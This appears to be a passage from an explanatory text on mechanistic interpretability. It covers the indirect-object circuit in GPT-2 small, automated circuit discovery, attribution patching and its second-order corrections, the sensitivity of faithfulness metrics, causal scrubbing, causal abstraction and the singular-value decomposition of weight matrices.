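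To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues next patched connections into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that direct attention away from "John" and named them S-inhibition heads, with S standing for subject. These four heads attend to the second "John", so the researchers patched connections into the heads' values at that position. They found heads that detect the repetition by attending either to the first "John" or to the word after it. Finally, they patched connections into the keys of the heads that attend to the word after the first "John" and found two previous-token heads.

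The complete circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record "John" at the word that follows it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Direct the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
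| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over copying when the name movers fail |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on information about where the unwanted name, "John", first appeared, rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that reversed one of these two signals. Reversing the position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, whereas reversing the name reduced it to only 1.77.

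Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to confuse the model. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should weaken the model's preference for "Mary" as the answer. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

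### Heads that hide behind other heads

The backup name movers show why ablating one component at a time can miss part of a circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads began to copy the correct name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less, with one of them starting to promote it.

A researcher who relied on this ablation would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching had detected them because it froze the other heads while measuring each head's direct effect on the logits, so the backups couldn't respond. Most of the backups have little effect in the intact network, so the same search had missed them. Wang and colleagues found them only after ablating the name movers and searching again. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of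 the network during training, but they did not test this.

The researchers then evaluated the circuit by three criteria. Each uses F, the average logit difference when they replace the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average activation on the corrupted prompts.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit C matches the full model M on the logit difference, F. The gap between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful despite being less complete.

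**Completeness** requires the circuit and model to remain similar after losing the same heads. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model still works because it has the other copy.

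The score was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. The smaller circuit did much worse on these tests. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

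**Minimality** asks whether each head v has a detectable role. It allows the researcher to choose a set K of other heads to remove first, so that backups don't conceal the effect of removing v:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of K. This threshold is low, and some heads barely met it. Removing head 9.0 after all the name movers and negative heads changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

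The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but ablating all of these later layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about names moves between positions, but the model also needs parameters outside the circuit to complete the task.

### Automating the search

Working backwards by hand took considerable effort even in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

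1. Start with the whole computational graph and choose a threshold.
2. Beginning at the output, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the original model. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the edge corrupted permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge, moving back towards the input.

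Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

Redundancy is a problem for this search too. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC can discard whichever one it tests first and keep the other. The order of testing affected the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the correct answer. It failed to find the negative name movers when it used logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that its results vary with the metric and the choice of corrupted prompts.

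### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The gradient is calculated in the clean run, for the output metric with respect to the activation, not a weight. The estimate would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the activation. Estimating the effect of every component or edge takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to calculate the gradients.

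The earlier network with output a × b shows how the estimate can go wrong. Since b = 2a, the output is 2a². Corrupting a from 1 to 0 changes the output from 2 to 0, a true effect of −2. The gradient at a = 1 is 4, so attribution patching gives an estimate of −4, twice the true size. Starting from the corrupted run is worse, because the gradient at a = 0 is zero and so the estimated effect of restoring a is also zero.

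*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which applies the estimate to edges, ranks them by its size and keeps the highest. On two of three tasks, it recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. The estimates fit the true patching effects poorly on a task about completing Python documentation (R² = 0.27), but an edge with a badly wrong score can still fall on the right side of the cut-off. Syed and colleagues point out that the circuits found by hand are also imperfect, so agreement with them is limited evidence of accuracy.

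Edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as ACDC does. The divergence is at its minimum in the unmodified model, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead. They also found that selecting edges with attribution patching and then running ACDC on those edges gave better results than attribution patching alone.

Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations. In the example, the gradient is 4a, which averages 2 as a goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying this average by the change of −1 gives the correct effect of −2. Each point requires another gradient calculation. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to edge attribution patching to make the circuits it finds more faithful.

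### Where the estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated what causes these errors. If δ is the change in an activation, the true effect of patching it is:

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the example, δ is −1 and H is 4, so the missing second term is +2. Adding it to the estimate of −4 gives the correct answer of −2.

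Zhang and Wang found that the curvature depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, rather than on the component being patched, such as the nonlinear function of an MLP neuron. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than leaving it uncorrected.

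Their correction calculates the second term for the whole network with one extra backward pass. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
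|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

Zhang and Wang write that a single step reduces this error by 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads. Only one of the 14 results in their main comparison shows a reduction that large, and in Pythia-410M the error more than doubled because the change in activation was too big for one step. Five steps worked better, but factual recall remained difficult. With the same number of backward passes, the five-step correction tied with integrated gradients in seven of nine comparisons and did better in the other two. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the largest models, where they estimated it would take about 25 days per task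 on one GPU.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the example it is 2/4, or 0.5. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, although most of the components it flagged had smaller errors. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

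Head 4.11 in GPT-2, one of the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, ranked seventh by true patching effect but 27th by attribution patching, which would exclude it from a circuit of 20 heads. The correction moved it up to 12th. But the "true" effect in all these comparisons is the effect of patching one component, so even a perfect correction would not identify a backup head that does nothing until another head fails.

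### A circuit's score depends on the ablation

To test a circuit, researchers have to choose how to disable the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they patched components or edges, which replacement values they used and whether they treated token positions separately.

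Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit and measured how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit retained. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87 per cent by replacing whole heads with averages, although they describe the circuit in terms of connections. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated edges instead. The closest match to the original hypothesis was to ablate edges and also follow the circuit's specified token positions, which gave a median well above 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token position. Resampling ablation also gave lower scores than using averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.

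The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 80 per cent, but the average of the ratios, 50 and 200 per cent, is 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave a much higher score.

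In the indirect-object data, the circuit reproduces the model's average preference for the correct name much better than it reproduces the strength of that preference on individual prompts. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points.

Some of these discrepancies come from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was known. One of its edges carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation sets the edge to zero, which destroys the information and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had judged three search methods that used resampling against the circuit that is correct for zero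 ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that is correct for resampling, and made them all search over edges, all three found it perfectly.

The same choice arises in language models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", and the model continued with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced that rate to 82.5 per cent, while replacing the input with a different number barely changed it (88.0 per cent). The head may help the model recognise that the text contains a number without affecting which number it predicts next. Whether the head belongs in the circuit depends on which of these behaviours the researcher wants to explain.

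Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify the ablation and metric along with the circuit, and test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges. Researchers have since worked on more formal tests and guarantees. Zhang and Wang cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who developed statistical tests of claims about circuits, and two 2026 projects on circuits with provable guarantees. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, which shows that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients gives unstable results when the prompts or the method's settings change.

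## How does causal scrubbing test a whole explanation?

Path patching can show that a connection matters without showing what information it carries. Wang and colleagues needed extra experiments to learn that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a position rather than a name. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which parts of the network matter and what each one represents, and an algorithm tests both claims together. It swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

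The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by an AI safety research organisation.

### A hypothesis made of two graphs

The behaviour to explain is an average over a dataset, usually the network's average loss. A hypothesis about it has three parts:

- G is a computational graph that gives the same result as the network on every input in the dataset.
- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand.
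- c is a map that pairs each node of I with its own node in G. Wherever I has a connection between two nodes, G must have one between their partners.

In Redwood Research's example, each input consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, node D reads A, B and C, and the loss compares D with the label. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether x₁ is above 3, B represents whether x₂ is above 3, and D represents whether at least one of these is true. Neither x₃ nor C corresponds to anything in I, so they should not matter.

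The map pairs nodes but doesn't specify which activation of A means "true". If A outputs 7 when x₁ is above 3 and −2 otherwise, it passes as easily as a node that outputs 1 and 0. The algorithm checks only whether inputs that agree on a feature are interchangeable, which is weaker than checking that the activation represents the feature. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses can pass.

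### Working back from the output

Suppose the dataset contains (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both labelled true. Since x₁ is above 3 in both, the hypothesis allows an experimenter to replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4). It doesn't allow the same swap for B, because x₂ is above 3 only in the first input. It does allow the swap for D, because each input has x₁ or x₂ above 3.

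The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run:

1. Choose a random reference input and keep its label.
2. Start at the output and look at the nodes that feed into it. For each one with a partner in I, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on that node's feature. This input becomes the new reference for everything upstream of the node.
3. For the nodes without a partner, draw one input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
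4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at each node with a partner, back to the network's input, then compute the output from this mixture.

Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss. One run that starts from (5, 6, 7) might draw these inputs:

| Node | What the drawn input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of x₁ and x₂ is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | x₁ is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
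| B | x₂ is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 2) |

B now represents "false", although x₂ was above 3 in the original input. This should not affect D, because A still represents "true" and D needs only one of them to be true. The swaps also continue below A and B. Only x₁ should matter to A, so A keeps x₁ = 4 from its drawn input but takes x₂ and x₃ from yet another input. Likewise, B keeps only x₂ = 3 from its drawn input.

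By the end, only the label of (5, 6, 7) remains. If the hypothesis is right, D still represents "true" and the loss stays the same. If B also depended on x₁, or D depended on C, the average loss would probably rise.

A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so it passes the test easily. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one important node permits no harmful swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. A score is therefore informative only if we also consider how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad claim and adding detail while watching how the score changes.

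### Why the replacements come from other inputs

The case for resampling ablation depends on what it means for a component not to matter. A component can have nothing to do with the behaviour under study even though later parts of the network use its output. Replacing that output with enormous numbers would in practice wreck the network, whereas it would be harmless if nothing used the output.

Redwood Research instead prefers the claim that the component's output carries none of the information about the current input that the behaviour depends on. Later components may still depend on the output having its usual size and spread. Resampling preserves both and breaks only the output's link with the current input.

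Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network, one without the component. This can distort the measured performance in either direction. If a model's estimates rise whenever an irrelevant module outputs its average value, mean ablation would seem to improve performance on examples where the model usually guesses too low and worsen it where the model usually guesses too high.

Removing all variation can also hide a component that matters. A network might rely on one module but have learned, through dropout, to switch to a backup when that module outputs zero. Zero ablation would activate the backup and make the module look useless. Resampling would keep the module active but give it misleading values, so performance would fall.

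Resampling has a limitation too, as Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer showed. Causal scrubbing detects only what varies across the dataset, so it counts parameters that supply a constant as unimportant, even if the network can't work without that constant.

### Rewriting the network

G does not have to follow the network's architecture. Any graph is acceptable if it gives the same results on the dataset. A researcher who thinks that an MLP layer computes some simple function f can split the layer into two nodes:

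MLP(x) = f(x) + [MLP(x) − f(x)]

The researcher then claims that only f(x) matters, and the algorithm resamples the remainder. If f describes the layer poorly, the remainder contains information the network uses, so resampling it raises the loss.

A direction can become a node in the same way. For example, the activation (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) along the direction (1, 1) and a remainder of (1, −1). On another input the activation might be (6, 0), which splits into (3, 3) and (3, −3). If only the part along the direction matters, the algorithm can combine (2, 2) from the current input with (3, −3) from the other and pass on (5, −1). A singular direction of a weight matrix could be a node in this way too.

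Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite the graph one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the posts. A table listing the network's output for every input in the dataset is an equivalent graph, but it doesn't explain how the network works. The nodes of a rewritten graph also don't have to correspond to any particular weights, so a high score might show that an MLP layer behaves like f on this dataset without showing which of the layer's parameters are responsible.

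### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing one matches an earlier opening one. The string "())(" has equal numbers but is unbalanced, because its second closing parenthesis has no earlier opening one left to match.

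The researchers already had an informal account of the model from earlier work, and they turned it into three claims:

- **Claim 1:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with "(". Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth is never negative. All three pass their results directly to the output.
- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only what they read at the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 has written the overall proportion of opening parentheses there.
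- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 uses a separate check of the depth at each position, counting from right to left.

The scores fell as the researchers added detail:

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

Some decline in performance is normal, because each added claim permits more swaps. Testing the full hypothesis combines pieces of up to 51 inputs in a single run. But a loss of 1.22 is far above the model's normal loss of 0.0003, so the hypothesis is missing some routes or misdescribes some features.

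The percentages depend heavily on the baseline. On this scale, 100 per cent is the model's normal loss and 0 per cent is 4.30, its loss when the researchers shuffle the labels. The shuffled loss is very high because the model's predictions are confident, and confident predictions add a lot to the loss when they are wrong.

A model that ignored its input could do much better than that. About 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent leads to a loss of only 0.57. With that loss as the baseline, claim 1 alone would score 48 per cent and the full hypothesis −113 per cent.

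The full hypothesis still captures some of what the model does, since the scrubbed model classifies 82 per cent of strings correctly, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high mainly because it assigns high probability to its wrong answers. The score of 72 per cent does not measure how much of the mechanism the researchers understood.

### Revising the account of induction

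A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a language model with two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, are induction heads, which continue repeated text.

The researchers scored the model only on texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. They also used a different scale than for the parenthesis checker: 100 per cent is the original loss of 0.160, and zero is 0.213, the loss when both induction heads take their outputs from an unrelated text. The scores therefore cover only the part of the model's performance that depends on these two heads, a difference in loss of 0.053.

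The researchers divided the standard account of induction, in which these heads rely on the marks left by a previous-token head, into claims about the induction heads' three inputs:

| Claim | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Values (what the heads copy) come only from token embeddings | 90% |
| Keys (what the heads match against) come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries (what the heads look for) come only from token embeddings | 51% |
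| All three together | 35% |

The low score for queries showed that this part of the explanation needed the most work. The researchers first took into account that other heads in the earlier layer usually attend to the current or previous token, which raised the combined score to 62 per cent. Letting keys and queries draw on the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76 per cent.

They then noticed that three earlier heads often attend to other copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91 per cent, but made the hypothesis less specific about what the heads do. They next tested the more specific claim that the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, and scrubbed the previous-token head again, which gave a score of 86 per cent. Adding a rough rule for places where the previous-token head behaves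 unusually, such as after quotation marks, raised the score to 89 per cent.

The improvement from 35 to 86 per cent corresponds to a fall in loss from about 0.194 to 0.167. This suggests that the standard account describes part of the mechanism but leaves out several routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with path patching, although their percentages measure a different quantity.

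These experiments test less than the parenthesis experiments do. The researchers used the network itself, with the supposedly unimportant connections removed, as the interpretation. The hypotheses therefore specify which connections and positions matter, but mostly don't specify what feature each activation represents.

### Wrong explanations that score well

If two features always occur together in a dataset, they sort its inputs into the same groups, and causal scrubbing can't tell them apart. Features that usually occur together are also easy to confuse. The first version of claim 1 left out the check that a string starts with "(", but still scored 88 per cent. The omission became visible only when the corrected version scored 93 per cent.

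The algorithm also swaps activations only when their features match exactly. If head 0.0 tracks the proportion of opening parentheses, its activations for proportions of 0.50 and 0.51 should be nearly interchangeable, but the algorithm won't swap them if the hypothesis names the exact proportion as the feature. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, since researchers accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. Exact matching can also leave claims about rare features untested. If only one text in the dataset has a certain name at three particular positions, the algorithm has no other text to swap activations with.

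An explanation can look more complete than it is if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour. Suppose a copying heuristic adds 4 to a logit difference, inhibitory heads subtract 1 and another mechanism adds 1, for a total of 4. If resampling reduces the last two contributions to zero on average, a hypothesis that contains only the heuristic also gives 4, so it appears to explain everything although it omits two mechanisms. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit are such inhibitory heads.

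Ignoring a correlation between errors can have the same effect. If two error terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from separate inputs reduces this to 2, so the scrubbed network is less noisy than the real one.

Something similar happened with an early version of claim 3 about the parenthesis checker. The researchers split the input to head 2.1 into several terms and drew each from a different string. This more specific hypothesis should have made the test harder to pass, but the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Mixing the terms had diluted misleading signals in individual strings, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

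They also constructed a case in which a false hypothesis improves performance. A model has to guess a bit that it can't compute, in a game with two modes:

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model does best by guessing in easy mode and answering "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points. Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, the algorithm can then substitute any input on which the model supposedly outputs 1. Half of these are easy inputs on which the model actually guesses 1, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points on such hard inputs half the time. This raises its overall average to about 2.6.

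A careful researcher would notice a result so far above the original. But in a larger hypothesis, a gain like this could cancel the losses from other mistakes and leave a score near 100 per cent. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes, but had not worked out how to combine hypotheses that rewrite the network in incompatible ways.

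Causal scrubbing is also limited by the computation it needs. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. In an interpretation with two nodes per layer and all possible connections between neighbouring layers, 10 layers give 1,024 paths and 20 layers give more than a million. The researchers had tried several times to fix this problem.

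### What do the scores mean?

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, commented on Redwood Research's post a few months later that he had been wrong to think he could interpret the scores. He could not tell whether "numbers like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis explanations meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

Shlegeris did not say which hypotheses or scale he meant. The published scores for the complete hypotheses are higher than his figures, at 35 per cent for the standard account of induction and 72 per cent for the parenthesis checker. Different scoring methods could explain the difference. Scoring the induction model on all tokens lowers its result, and claim 1 about the parenthesis checker scores 48 per cent when measured against a constant guess. It is not known whether his figures came from either calculation.

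He added that a score around 95 per cent would have made him sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct. For lower scores, he wanted to judge an explanation by its usefulness, such as whether it helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail or distinguish between two mechanisms the model might be using. Researchers could still search for explanations with high scrubbing scores, but they would measure success by these tasks.

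In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, including mediocre scores for the indirect-object circuit. Those results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He thought that nobody had yet produced very faithful explanations of models larger than toys, and doubted that anyone could. He suspected that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing because it is tedious to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

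One researcher replied that there had been some follow-up. He had written his own version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris accepted these examples, but they all involve very small models, so they don't contradict his doubts about larger ones.

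Thomas Kwa asked whether those doubts also applied to sparse circuits without human labels, like the ones ACDC finds, if they proved useful for some other task. Another commenter answered that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no firm view on unlabelled circuits. Researchers may therefore be able to show which components matter even if they can't show what each one represents. An earlier commenter had worried that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for calling something a circuit.

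Low scores support Shlegeris's conclusion only if better hypotheses would not raise them. In the induction model, a few revisions raised the score a great deal, though each made the explanation more complicated. We don't yet know whether revisions would do the same in a large model while leaving an explanation that people could still follow, and few have used causal scrubbing to find out.

### How causal abstraction differs

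Another group had already developed a similar approach. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. They express causal scrubbing, causal tracing and path patching in terms of this theory, and classify causal scrubbing as an ablation method.

Their basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. The researcher performs the same intervention on the network and on the interpretation, then checks whether their outputs still match. In the example with A, B and D, the researcher could run both the network and the interpretation on (2, 0, 4), for which D represents "false", and set A to its value from (8, 0, 4). The interpretation predicts that D will change to "true", and the network has to change in the same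 way.

Interchange interventions can test whether changing a feature changes the output as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour if the interpretation is correct, and it never compares the network's output with the interpretation's output.

This difference can lead to opposite results. Suppose the behaviour to explain is D's output, with no loss after it. A researcher describes A and B correctly but thinks D outputs "true" only if both conditions hold. Causal scrubbing swaps A's activation between inputs that agree about x₁ and B's between inputs that agree about x₂. D's output never changes, so the mistaken hypothesis gets a perfect score. An ordinary run on (8, 0, 4) reveals the mistake, because the network outputs "true" and the hypothesis predicts "false".

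In Redwood Research's version of the example, the loss follows D, and causal scrubbing would reveal the error. Under the mistaken hypothesis, (8, 0, 4) and (2, 0, 4) would be interchangeable at D, since neither has both numbers above 3. Swapping them would change D's output and, on average, raise the loss.

Causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy of the input, so two later nodes that use the same activation can receive values from different inputs, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention gives both nodes the same value. A commenter on Redwood Research's post compared the two methods in detail and found hypotheses that one accepts and the other rejects, but was unsure how common or serious such disagreements are.

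Some differences between causal abstraction and causal scrubbing have narrowed. Causal abstraction experiments used to change one variable at a time, while causal scrubbing made all its swaps together. Newer versions of causal abstraction allow several interventions at once, and Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interventions, in which the result of one determines the value used in the next. Distributed interchange interventions can target a feature spread across many neurons, much as rewriting G in causal scrubbing can turn a direction into a node.

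Both methods need a researcher to propose the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong pairings between network and interpretation may miss real causal structure. According to one of its authors, ACDC drew on causal scrubbing but doesn't need a detailed hypothesis, though the researcher still has to work out what information is carried by the connections it finds.

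## What does the singular-value decomposition of a weight matrix show?

Researchers can apply SVD to a weight matrix without running inputs through the model, which every intervention described so far requires, and without proposing an explanation first, which causal scrubbing requires. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, decomposed weight matrices from the GPT-2 models and found that they could read many of the singular directions as lists of related words. The network may not use a direction just because it is readable, so they and later researchers also deleted directions to see what changed.

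### Reading a direction as words

The unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits, can give token scores to any vector of the right length, including a singular direction. Millidge and Black's method has three steps:

1. Decompose a weight matrix, such as a head's OV matrix or either matrix of an MLP layer.
2. Choose a term and take the direction that lies in the residual stream. For an MLP layer's first matrix this is the input direction, which the layer reads. For its second matrix it is the output direction, which the layer writes. Both directions of an OV matrix qualify.
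3. Multiply the direction by the unembedding matrix and read the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix has rows (3, 1) for "fire", (−3, 1) for "ice" and (0, 2) for "the". The direction (1, 0) gives them scores of 3, −3 and 0, so "fire" has the highest score. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, because reversing both directions of a term in the decomposition leaves their product unchanged. A researcher should therefore also read the opposite direction, (−1, 0), which gives "ice" the highest score.

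In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, the directions of head 22.10 covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Those of head 22.8 mostly concerned places, though one concerned computer operating systems. Head 22.3 had no overall theme, but it had separate directions for cold, rain, dogs and the undead, and one pair of opposites, fire and ice. In head 22.2, some directions picked out punctuation and others made no sense to the researchers.

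The strongest direction was usually among the least informative. It tended to have the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. Davis Brown, who had decomposed the weights of image-recognition networks with colleagues, also found the strongest direction harder to interpret than the rest. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture shared by many image classes.

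As a control, Millidge and Black projected the singular directions of random matrices and found no meaningful groups of words, so the unembedding matrix doesn't make every direction look sensible. But other directions in the same trained matrix might be just as readable, so this control doesn't show that singular directions are the right ones to read. Projecting random mixtures of the trained directions would be a stricter control.

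### How many directions are readable?

Millidge and Black labelled by hand the 40 strongest directions of the first matrix in each MLP layer of GPT-2 medium, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They called a direction interpretable if about 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens shared a meaning, and they counted most of the doubtful cases as uninterpretable.

GPT-3 then labelled the 30 strongest directions of each MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. It was prompted to identify what the words for each direction had in common, and prompted again to judge whether its answer was correct. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps, and about 70 to 80 per cent did.

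| Trend in the share judged interpretable | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| From early to late layers | Rises | Rises, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| From strong to weak directions | Low, then high, then lower again | Roughly flat |

Millidge and Black call the disagreement over strong and weak directions a major inconsistency. GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for unrelated words, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The prompt may also have contributed, because one of its worked examples gave "prepositions" as the correct label for a list of common words and punctuation marks. This would make GPT-3 more likely to accept the strongest directions that people had rejected.

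The researchers had no known correct labels to check against, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. The figure of 70 to 80 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-3 found a theme and then gave a further answer consistent with it.

Even a correct label is limited evidence about how the network works. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, applies SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document, and it also produces readable themes without a neural network. A readable direction may therefore show only that the weights reflect which words tend to occur together.

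### What can the weights offer without data?

Unlike activation patching, decomposing a weight matrix doesn't depend on choosing the right prompts, so in principle it could reveal a harmful behaviour that no test prompt had triggered. Millidge and Black compare this approach to static analysis, in which programmers check source code without running it.

It also lets researchers search the whole network for a topic. Millidge and Black converted a list of words into a vector and looked for singular directions with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.15. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) A search for words about fire found the fire direction, along with directions for ice and rain. But the search is rough. When they converted a direction into its top tokens and back into a vector, the result had a similarity of only about 0.5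 to the original.

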